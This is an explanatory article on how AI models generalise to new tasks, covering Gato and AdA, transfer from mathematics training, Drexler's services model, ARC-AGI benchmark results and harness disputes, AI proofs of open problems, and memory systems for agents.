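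These numbers don't apply to language models. Every test task was another price list, so the experiment covered only new tasks of a known kind, and a model that had mastered it would be useless for anything else. Raventós and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to divide internet text into tasks and count them. So nobody can tell from a model's training data whether it is above the threshold for, say, legal drafting.

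Variety may not help if the training tasks offer a shortcut, as the rule descriptions did for one of Gangloff and Hůla's puzzle networks.

### Gato and the Adaptive Agent

DeepMind built two well-known systems by training on a much wider range of tasks. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained the first, Gato, on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, write captions for images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm, using the same weights. Gato handled text, images, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints as tokens, so one network could process all of them. The context determined the kind of output. For example, if the recent tokens came from an Atari game, Gato produced a button press.

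Gato had 1.2 billion weights and learned from recorded examples rather than by trial and error, according to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023), a survey. It showed that a single network of modest size can learn hundreds of very different skills. There was weaker evidence that learning one skill helped with the others. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on robots and simulated agents, concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from learning all its tasks in one network, although its developers expected larger versions to generalise much better.

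The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, had a narrower range, but its developers designed it to learn new tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team describe how they trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D world, where it moved around and carried objects to solve problems. They identify three ingredients in its ability to learn new tasks. The first was a vast range of tasks that varied smoothly, so that most tasks closely resembled some others. The second was a large memory, which let the network use what had happened earlier in its attempts at a task. The third was an automatic curriculum that kept choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's current ability, because an agent learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails.

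The team then tested AdA on tasks held out of training. It tried possible solutions, kept track of what worked, and solved problems within minutes, about as quickly as people did. Its weights did not change during the tests, so this was in-context learning. The transformers had shown the same ability with price lists, and AdA showed it with exploration and physical movement. AdA also had the same limitation, because the new tasks all came from the simulated world it had trained in.

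Later systems usually start from a pretrained model instead of an untrained network. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent built on a model that already handled text and images. Its developers first trained it on examples from robot control, navigation, video games and operating computer screens. The resulting agent was capable but rarely recovered from its own mistakes, because the examples were not varied enough. In one simulated task, picking up objects in unfamiliar rooms, the finished agent succeeded 83% of the time and beat a specialist trained by reinforcement learning with direct access to the simulator's exact state. On other tests it matched or came close to purpose-built systems. This is some evidence against the view that training on many tasks always reduces performance, though the agent also benefited from what its base model had learned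 in pretraining.

*OmniActor* (2025) lists several newer agents that combine screen and robot tasks. One of them treats finding a button on a screen and finding a way through a room as the same type of problem, in which each action leads to a new situation.

### Whether training in mathematics helps elsewhere

Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, partly because a computer can check the answers. Business plans and medical opinions are much harder to check, so it would be very useful if a model that got better at mathematics also got better at everything else.

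*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that did well in mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains did not carry over to other subjects. The training method was the best predictor of whether they did. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually improved in other subjects, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at tasks that needed little reasoning.

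These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions that a larger model had written. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

| Test (% correct) | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
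|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The two copies ended up about equally good at competition mathematics. But the copy that learned by imitation lost about a quarter of its programming score and became much worse at following instructions. The other copy improved on every test in the table, though its instruction-following improved only slightly.

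Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. The base model had no training as an assistant, so its score of 10.7% on planning could be partly due to answers in the wrong format. Training on any set of questions and answers might fix that.

Low starting scores also distort the transferability index, the summary measure that Huan and colleagues use, so the individual scores are more informative. The index is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, as a percentage. A third copy, which imitated solutions without long reasoning, has an index of 741 for other reasoning tasks, by far the highest in the experiment, yet it got worse at programming and at medical questions. Its index is high almost entirely because its planning score rose from 10.7% to 69.3% and its improvement in mathematics was small.

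The training method matters so much because reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model could already produce, whereas imitation pulls it towards another model's way of writing. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's next-token probabilities much less than imitation did. In mathematics, it mainly changed the probabilities of words that connect steps of an argument, such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed those of many words unrelated to the problem.

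They also measured how far the network's internal activity shifted, but the results were less convincing. On tests that need little reasoning, the average shift was 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after imitating the long solutions. Such a small difference can hardly explain why one copy followed instructions correctly 70% of the time and the other 42%.

So reinforcement learning in one subject can improve others, at least in a model that is already broad. The experiment used one base model and one subject, so it can't show whether training on ten subjects would transfer further or make them interfere with one another. It also doesn't show that mathematics created the other abilities. The base model's pretraining had included a huge amount of code and science, and the extra training may mostly have made the model better at using what it had already learned. If so, the training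 would transfer much less to a subject that pretraining had hardly covered. Unwanted traits can also spread between tasks.

### One general system or many services

In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) distinguished two ways AI could come to do well at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system specifically for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can understand new tasks with little or no training on them.

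A company that wants to automate tax returns could collect thousands of completed forms from each country and train a model on them, or it could train a model so broadly that it can follow the instructions on a form it has never processed. The first, task-based approach is reliable where there is plenty of data, but the company has to repeat it for every country, and it fails when a government introduces a new form. It is also poorly suited to work that rarely repeats, such as managing a company through a merger.

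Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that specialised systems could add up to general intelligence. His model, comprehensive AI services, starts from the observation that people want AI to do things for them, such as translate a letter or design a part, and that simpler services can combine into more complex ones. One of these services would be developing new services.

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile that covers part of it. A request goes to the service whose tile it falls on. Suppose an invoice arrives in Finnish. One service reads the scan, another translates it, and a third applies the tax rules. If no service for Finnish tax exists, the request falls into a gap between tiles, and a development service builds the missing one. Only the first request of this kind is slow and resource-intensive.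 As long as the gaps can be filled, the collection of services can learn to do anything a general system could, even though no single service is general.

Drexler expected specialisation for several reasons. He wrote that it would be surprising if one network design turned out to be best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating French. He expected diminishing returns from stretching one system over all human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what generalisation on that scale would mean. Specialisation can also appear inside a single system. Drexler cited a 2017 translation network with thousands of small sub-networks, called experts, and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts came to handle different aspects of language, although nobody had assigned them these roles.

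Drexler thought a specialised service could have broad knowledge. A good translator needs to know about history, chemistry and much else, and an AI translator could have all that knowledge and still only translate. He also distinguished the ability to learn from competence. Even a perfectly general learning algorithm would need time and data for each thing it learned, so it could never be competent at everything.

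His report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and he was wrong about how developers would build specialised services. A single language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. Baxter's formula helps explain why. A developer who trains a separate network for every service needs the large amount of data b each time. Pretraining needs it only once, and each service built on the pretrained model then needs only something like a, in the form of some fine-tuning or a page of instructions. This works if the new service is similar enough to what the model learned in pretraining. Where it isn't, as with protein structures, separate specialised systems have remained common.

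Other parts of his model have held up better. Companies do sell AI as services, and they often divide a large job among many copies of a model, each with its own instructions and tools. These copies serve as his specialists, although they usually have the same weights. AI also does a growing share of AI development, and many large models contain experts like the ones he described.

Ngo's two routes have partly merged. Pretraining follows the generalisation-based route, and developers then add fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on particular kinds of work, which is closer to the task-based route. Which route an ability came from matters for oversight because developers know which tasks they trained for and can test those, but they have no list of the abilities that come from generalisation.

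Drexler thought services would be safer than a self-modifying agent partly because development and use would remain separate. A dedicated process would build a stable product for a specific purpose, and testers could examine it thoroughly before release. A frozen language model is also stable, but it has no specific purpose, so testers can check only a small part of what people will use it for.

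## What tests show about generalisation to new tasks

Developers have no list of the abilities a model gained through generalisation, so they have to look for them by giving it tasks it did not train on. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that lets researchers compare many models. But once a benchmark becomes well known, its questions spread across the internet and into training data, and developers can prepare their models for it. Researchers then can't tell from a high score alone whether a model is good at unfamiliar problems or just well practised at the kind in the benchmark.

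### How puzzles stop being new

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI series to make practice less useful. He released the first version, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The test-taker has to work out the rule, for example that loose blocks fall until they hit something, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official scores come from puzzles that developers can't access.

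This worked for about five years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is the technical report on the third version, published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. It reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles. Models that only continued text remained poor at them, however large they became. Progress came with reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. By November 2026, the top scores in ARC Prize's *Results* were 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the harder second one.

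The foundation thinks that practice explains part of this. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles of the same type, check the solutions with a program, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, almost any private puzzle will closely resemble something in the training data. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, it sent the model grids of plain numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the benchmark's colour code. So ARC puzzles were well represented in its training, though we can't tell from this how much they raised its score.

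Even a narrow model can score well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, tiny by current standards, that learned only from ARC data. After roughly four hours on one chip, it solved about 76% of the first version's public test puzzles, but it scored only about 17% on the second version. The network could handle new rules of a familiar kind, the middle step of generalisation, but it lost most of that ability when the same kind of puzzle became harder.

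### A game without instructions

ARC Prize launched the third version in March 2026, replacing puzzles with 135 handmade games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing changes until they act. The games come with no instructions or stated goal. At launch, the models were told in their prompt only that they were playing a game, that they should win, and how to submit a move.

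In one public game, cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player wins by rotating and dipping the container to match a pattern in the top-left corner. A newcomer must discover what the keys do, guess that the pattern is a target, and plan the moves. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. They also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs. The 25 public games are easier than the 110 private ones, which mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less than practice did with the grid puzzles.

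For the human comparison, at least ten members of the public tried each game once, without training. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished every level, and this is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Many individual players fail. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six of ten players finished the public game vc33, and five of 14 finished wa30.

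The baseline for a level, h, is the number of actions taken by the median player among those who completed it. If the AI takes a actions, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the level's score as:

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the median player gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. No game score can exceed 100%. Suppose a game has five levels and the median player needs ten actions for each. An AI takes ten actions on each of the first two levels, 20 on each of the next two, and never finishes the last. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15, or about 32%, although it completed four of the five levels.

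Only moves in the game count as actions, and the model can reason for any length of time between them. The rule therefore measures how much experience of a game a system needs, which is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. But it does not correct for what the system knew beforehand.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next releases, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and describes what went wrong in 160 recorded games.

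Most often, a model noticed what a key did but could not use this to understand the game. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had found the key for rotating and the key for painting by its sixth move but never combined them. The models also mistook games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. Sometimes they won a level by luck. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions with a false idea of what clicking did, then relied on that idea in the second level and got stuck.

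OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had extended the trend to predict that models would reach the maximum score by the end of the year. Models did so in about two months. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November.

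GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This figure must refer to the runs that scored about 99%, because a model that beat the baseline on that many levels could not have scored only 62.7% in total. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play, which the models in the spring had failed to do.

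ARC Prize also runs a competition in which teams build systems specifically for its tests. Entries have to run offline, and those for the games can use a single graphics processor for up to nine hours. The foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises them. Four teams passed 85% on the private grid puzzles of the second version. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the contest for interactive games with 72.56%. It had won a preview competition in 2025 with 12.58%, using a network to predict which actions would change the screen and otherwise relying largely on trial and error.

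The competition shows how much people can achieve by preparing a system for a known type of test. It is less clear how much the labs prepared their general-purpose models. ARC Prize can keep its games secret, but it can't inspect the labs' training data, and the labs had months to generate games in the same format. The scores of other models from the second half of 2026 give some indication of how much preparation took place.

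| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles) | ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The first four models are good or excellent at the puzzles but very poor at the games, although both use coloured grids and require almost no outside knowledge. The skill they had learned on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to a related but unfamiliar kind of problem. Some of the difference may come from the harness, which ARC Prize's table doesn't specify.

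When the games were new in March, they came closer than the puzzles to testing unfamiliar tasks, the hardest step, and the models failed them. By September, developers knew the format, though not the private games. GPT-6 Astra's result is strong evidence for the middle step, but it is strong evidence for the hardest step only if OpenAI had not trained the model on many similar games.

### What the two harnesses carry forward

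A game can last for hundreds of moves, and the model receives a separate request for each one. The software around the model, called a harness, has to carry information from one request to the next. ARC Prize originally passed on the model's full reply but not the hidden reasoning behind it, and refused to use a more elaborate harness for official scores. Its early tests supported that decision. With a harness that Duke University researchers built while working with three public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but still scored 0% on another game, BP35. The harness contained strategies that suited some games, so the score partly measured its designers' ingenuity.

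ARC Prize took the jump on TR87 as evidence that perception of the grids was not holding the models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) disputes this and argues that how well systems do depends more on perception than on planning.

OpenAI objected to the official setup in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two of its own settings and got 38.3% instead of 7.8%. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarised old material instead of cutting it off when the context window filled up. Chollet largely accepted the objection. He ruled out any harness that was custom-made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer could use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies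 made comparisons less equal, but could accept this if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects during a game. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
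| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's results page does not name the harness behind the 97.7%, but it is presumably the Provider Adapter, since Faisal gives 81.2% as the Standard score.)

The two harnesses differ in how much of its own work the model keeps, and neither gives it any information about the games. Suppose a model playing cd82 has ruled out three theories about the pattern in the corner. If its notes mention only what the keys do, it may test the same theories again, and each repeated test uses up actions. With the Provider Adapter, it still has the reasoning that ruled them out. Keeping that reasoning also saves money. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

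The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly attributes the gap to the software. But the Standard score also depends on software, since a model can't play unless something sends it the screen, so both scores measure a model and its software together. The Standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, although it gives a lot of weight to note-taking. The higher score is a better guide to what customers can get. Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter.

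In both cases the weights are frozen, so the model can learn about a game only in context. The adapter's higher scores show that frontier models can learn a new game about as efficiently as people when they keep access to their earlier reasoning. They don't show whether a model would play the same game better a week later.

### Whether AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, claimed that an "AGI era" had begun with GPT-6 Astra, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI based this on the 99.9% score. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI made the narrower and fair claim that the model had effectively matched humans on this benchmark.

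ARC Prize said it was not claiming AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover only a small share of those skills. Few jobs resemble the games, which have simple controls and clear rules, pause until the player acts, and take most people who finish one less than ten minutes.

The efficiency comparison is also incomplete. GPT-6 Astra's run with the adapter cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved, or at most about $21 per game. The model was more efficient in its use of actions and far less efficient in its use of money. (Prices for AI fall quickly, so this could soon change.)

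A weakness in ARC Prize's position is that if it replaces each test as soon as a model passes, no score can ever confirm AGI. It has also written that we can declare AGI once an artificial system matches the learning efficiency of humans, and a model now scores 100% on its only formal measure of learning efficiency. Yet the foundation is already preparing a fourth version of the test for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. ARC Prize accepts to some extent that no score can confirm AGI, since it describes its purpose as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, which moves as AI improves. A test that models fail helps measure that gap, but once a model passes, the test shows only that the gap is somewhere else.

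The result also settles little under other definitions of AGI. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues would still want evidence of lasting memory, and the definition in OpenAI's charter is about economically valuable work, not games.

### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid one of the difficulties with benchmarks, that a model may have been trained on the answers. AI solved several of the most famous unsolved problems in the autumn of 2026.

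Kristjan Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonia's public broadcaster, that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. The problem concerns the equations for flowing fluids. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. A few mathematicians coordinated the process but did not contribute to the mathematics. Port reports an estimated cost of at least $10 million for computing and electricity.

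The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's AI for about six weeks on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and announced the proof on 20 November. He provided the initial strategy, and the AI later came up with several surprising and crucial steps.

On 4 December OpenAI announced a disproof of the smooth version of the Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. Its model constructed infinitely many spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) quotes the Stanford mathematician Ciprian Manolescu, who said the proof contained new ideas and partly built on his work.

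In its December results, ARC Prize described this kind of success as working exhaustively through problems that people have already stated formally. That seems to understate it, given what Alpöge and Manolescu said about new ideas. ARC Prize argues more convincingly in its technical report that reasoning models can automate a field if their training covered the field's knowledge and something can check their answers exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well.

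The proofs are therefore evidence of the middle step of generalisation on extraordinarily difficult problems. Each problem was new to the models and to everyone else, but the models had practised proving theorems extensively. The proofs also show what AI can do at its best, when it has thousands of attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct one. A failed attempt at a proof wastes only computing time, whereas an accountant needs to get a tax return right in far fewer attempts.

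### Robots and spreadsheets

Controlling a body tests breadth better because it has little in common with writing or proving theorems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on real Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

Sorting parts is only one kind of job, though, and Google DeepMind made this model for robots. The result is evidence for the easiest step of generalisation, but it doesn't show whether a general-purpose language model could control a body as well as it writes.

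Even GPT-6.2 Astra is uneven in ordinary office work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions using real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It probably gets some questions right every time and often gets others wrong. If instead all the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, this score would imply about 91% accuracy on a single attempt, since 0.91⁵ is roughly 0.625.

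In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. This is one user's opinion, but a model can easily get better at hard problems while getting worse at following a user's wishes, because the two abilities depend on different parts of its training.

The same model got a perfect score on the unfamiliar games but made mistakes when looking up figures in spreadsheets, even though the spreadsheet task is much closer to the easiest step of generalisation, new examples of a familiar task. The three steps describe how new a task is, but other things also make a task hard. The games are small and give the model immediate feedback on every move, so it can discover and correct a mistaken idea. A wrong figure from a spreadsheet looks just like a right one, so the model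 may get no sign of its mistake.

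## Learning after release through context and stored memory

A clerk who notices a wrong figure can tell the assistant. But while the weights are frozen, the correction helps later only if it is still in the context window or the harness has saved it and added it back to the context.

### Learning within a session

To predict the next token, a language model uses attention, which compares each position in the context window with the earlier ones and takes more information from those that seem relevant. Suppose a model processes an invoice for a €900 laptop and gives "asset" a probability of 70%. If the window also contains a clerk's correction, the same weights might give "asset" only 3%. Once the correction leaves the window, the probability returns to 70%.

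Researchers showed in 2020 that a large language model could learn many kinds of task from a few examples in its context, as *Continual Learning Exam* recounts. Context windows have since grown to about a million tokens, or several novels' worth of text, so the simplest form of memory is to leave the whole history in the window. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 memory methods with models that relied on a long context and found that the long-context models remained highly competitive. Stored memory helped most when tasks were difficult or the current context didn't contain enough information.

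Models use long contexts less reliably than short ones, a problem that Pacchiardi and colleagues call context rot. OpenAI tests for it by having a model find one of eight similar passages in a long text. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, but 73.8% on texts up to twice as long. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3%, so this weakness is shrinking fast. But finding a passage is easier than what an accounting assistant may have to do, which is to combine dozens of corrections from different weeks, some of which replaced others.

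Long contexts are also expensive. At Astra's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, each request that fills the million-token window costs about $10, before any discount for reused input.

### The memory loop

Stored memory saves space in the context window by putting only selected information back into it. The system identifies information worth noting, writes it to a store outside the model, retrieves it when it seems relevant, and acts on it. Researchers at Berkeley published an early version, MemGPT, in 2023. *Why Google AI's Jeff Dean and Hugging Face's CEO are backing a startup* (Buntz, 2025) compares MemGPT's context window to a computer's working memory and its external store to a disk. The model moves information between the two.

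*Continual Learning Exam* expresses this as an update rule. Slightly simplified, it is:

(θ, m′) = U(θ, m, e)

Here θ stands for the weights, m for the stored memory, e for the new experience and U for the procedure that updates the system. The update changes the memory from m to m′ and leaves the weights unchanged. U usually has the model select what to record, and that selection is partly random, so two copies of a model can store different memories after the same experience.

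To retrieve notes, the harness often converts each one into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same with the current request and fetches the notes with the closest lists. The note "laptops under €1,000: expense" will probably turn up for an invoice that mentions a notebook computer, even though the words differ. It may not turn up if the invoice only mentions "IT equipment, see attachment", and then the assistant repeats its old mistake. The clerk sees the same mistake whether the assistant failed to retrieve the note, retrieved it and ignored it, or never made it.

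An instruction file avoids the search, because the harness loads it at the start of every session. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this is a text file called CLAUDE.md. But the instructions take up space in every session, even when they don't apply. A skill file is a compromise that the harness loads only for tasks that seem to need it. It contains a procedure, such as a checklist or some code.

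Several instances can also share a memory store, as in the accounts department. A rule that one instance learns, whether right or wrong, can then reach all the others within five minutes.

### Memory in Codex and Muse Wonder

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can work on one problem for so long that its context window fills up. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, but OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed. These losses add up because each new summary builds on the last. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving ten is about 35%.

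OpenAI introduced a different method with GPT-6 Astra. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from those notes. Omissions therefore matter less, provided the model searches when it needs to. OpenAI launched the method as an experimental setting and planned to make it the default within weeks.

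Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes the model's Active Memory feature, which is meant to carry what matters to a user from one conversation to the next and bring back the details relevant to the current task. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, said it can do this across "days, weeks, months", according to The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026).

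There is little published evidence for those months. Meta says Muse Wonder beat three rival models on MemoryBench, a test Meta designed. Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d'IA « frontier »* (2026) explains that the test uses conversations of 64,000 to 100,000 tokens, with many irrelevant exchanges and details that update or contradict earlier ones. Finding the current fact in such a conversation is useful, but the whole conversation would fit easily into a modern context window. Good memory for conversations also may not help much with other work. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *MemGym* that memory systems developed for chat benchmarks transfer poorly to programming and web browsing.

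### Whether agents improve with practice

To measure learning from experience, researchers need tasks that a model can't already do from its training. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with strange rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. An agent with fixed weights plays each game five times, or ten times for the five hardest, and has to discover the rules from what happens.

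The researchers varied what the agent kept from one attempt to the next. They measured learning gain, which is the average score over the last two or three attempts minus the average over the first two or three.

| What carries over between attempts | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 |
| Complete record of earlier attempts | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Lessons written after each attempt (Reflexion) | +14.8 | +11.6 |
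| Reusable reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | +8.3 | +12.3 |
| Procedures from successful attempts only (AWM) | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| A rewritten prompt and a helper program (EvoTest) | +1.8 | +9.4 |
| Files the agent manages itself (OpenCode, a coding harness) | +17.1 | +21.3 |

Neither model improved without memory, so their gains with memory must come mostly from the experience they kept. Opus 5 had an even larger gain, 27.1, in Claude Code, the harness its developer built. Because the measure compares early and late attempts, it partly hides any improvement made right after the first attempt. Kimi K3 with EvoTest may have improved a lot at that point, since it had one of the highest average scores among the memory methods.

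Li and colleagues also recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game. The best student on each game had a peak score of 84.3 on average, compared with 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. But the agent had the higher average over all attempts, 62.3 against 53.5. The human figures come from the best player on each game, so a typical student's peak score would be lower. The students tried more varied strategies, while the agents tended to stay with one that worked reasonably well.

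Remembering what worked is less useful when the details change. In some games, the researchers changed the characters or layout between attempts but kept the rules. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement then fell from 4.9 points per attempt to 2.2, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In a game about pleasing bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch.

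*Continual Learning Exam* is much closer to office work. It contains 120 series of five professional assignments, in which later assignments build on earlier ones. In one series, an engineer lists the bug fixes missing from a chip design, then uses that list to test the design, adapt the fixes and write a notice for customers. An agent keeps its memory throughout, but a failed assignment ends the series. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 86% of the first assignments when it could revise its work once after feedback. It completed only 23% of the series.

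This is a poor result for an assistant that is supposed to take over a job, but it doesn't show how much the agent learned, because later assignments have longer checklists and one missed item fails the whole assignment. The benchmark's developers point out that to measure learning, they would need to compare the results with runs in which the agent's memory is reset before each series, but they haven't published that comparison.

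*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory and found that memory often made them worse. It tested five memory and skill methods with three models from earlier in 2026, on tasks that included programming, web research and customer service. GPT-5.4 completed 45.8% of the tasks without memory. When the different kinds of task arrived in mixed order, one method raised this to 50.4% and another lowered it to 42.4%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the customer service tasks, where results varied greatly from run to run, so it is uncertain.

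The agents in this experiment were never told the correct answers and had to judge their own work. This may be why memory helped less reliably than in the games, which gave every attempt a score. An assistant whose user corrects it is better placed to learn than one that has to guess whether it did well.

### How notes go wrong

A stored note can harm an agent's later performance by turning a guess into a lasting rule. In one of Li and colleagues' games, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent using EvoTest added a rule to its prompt to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. A complete record would have shown that it had tried only one. Li and colleagues conclude that raw records can support better learning than summaries. This was clearly true for Kimi K3, but results for Opus 5 were mixed.

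Skill files have a similar problem. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) had agents practise on a set of tasks and repeatedly rewrite a skill file, then tested the file on new tasks of the same kind. Of the 36 finished skill files, 21 improved results on the practice tasks. Only five of those kept the whole improvement on new tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. In ten of the 36 cases, the agent would have done better on the new tasks without a skill file.

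The bad files often turned a detail of one task into a rule for all of them. For example, one agent took an instruction to create a summary file when a task required one and rewrote it to apply to every task. That edit raised the practice score by five percentage points but lowered the score on new tasks by five.

Piao and colleagues kept only a general guide on how to write skills. The model wrote a new skill for each task and discarded it afterwards. This method beat the best existing one on all six of their benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points, but it also allowed the agent to retry once, which the others did not. Keeping a general guide, like keeping a complete record, avoids turning a single case into a fixed rule.

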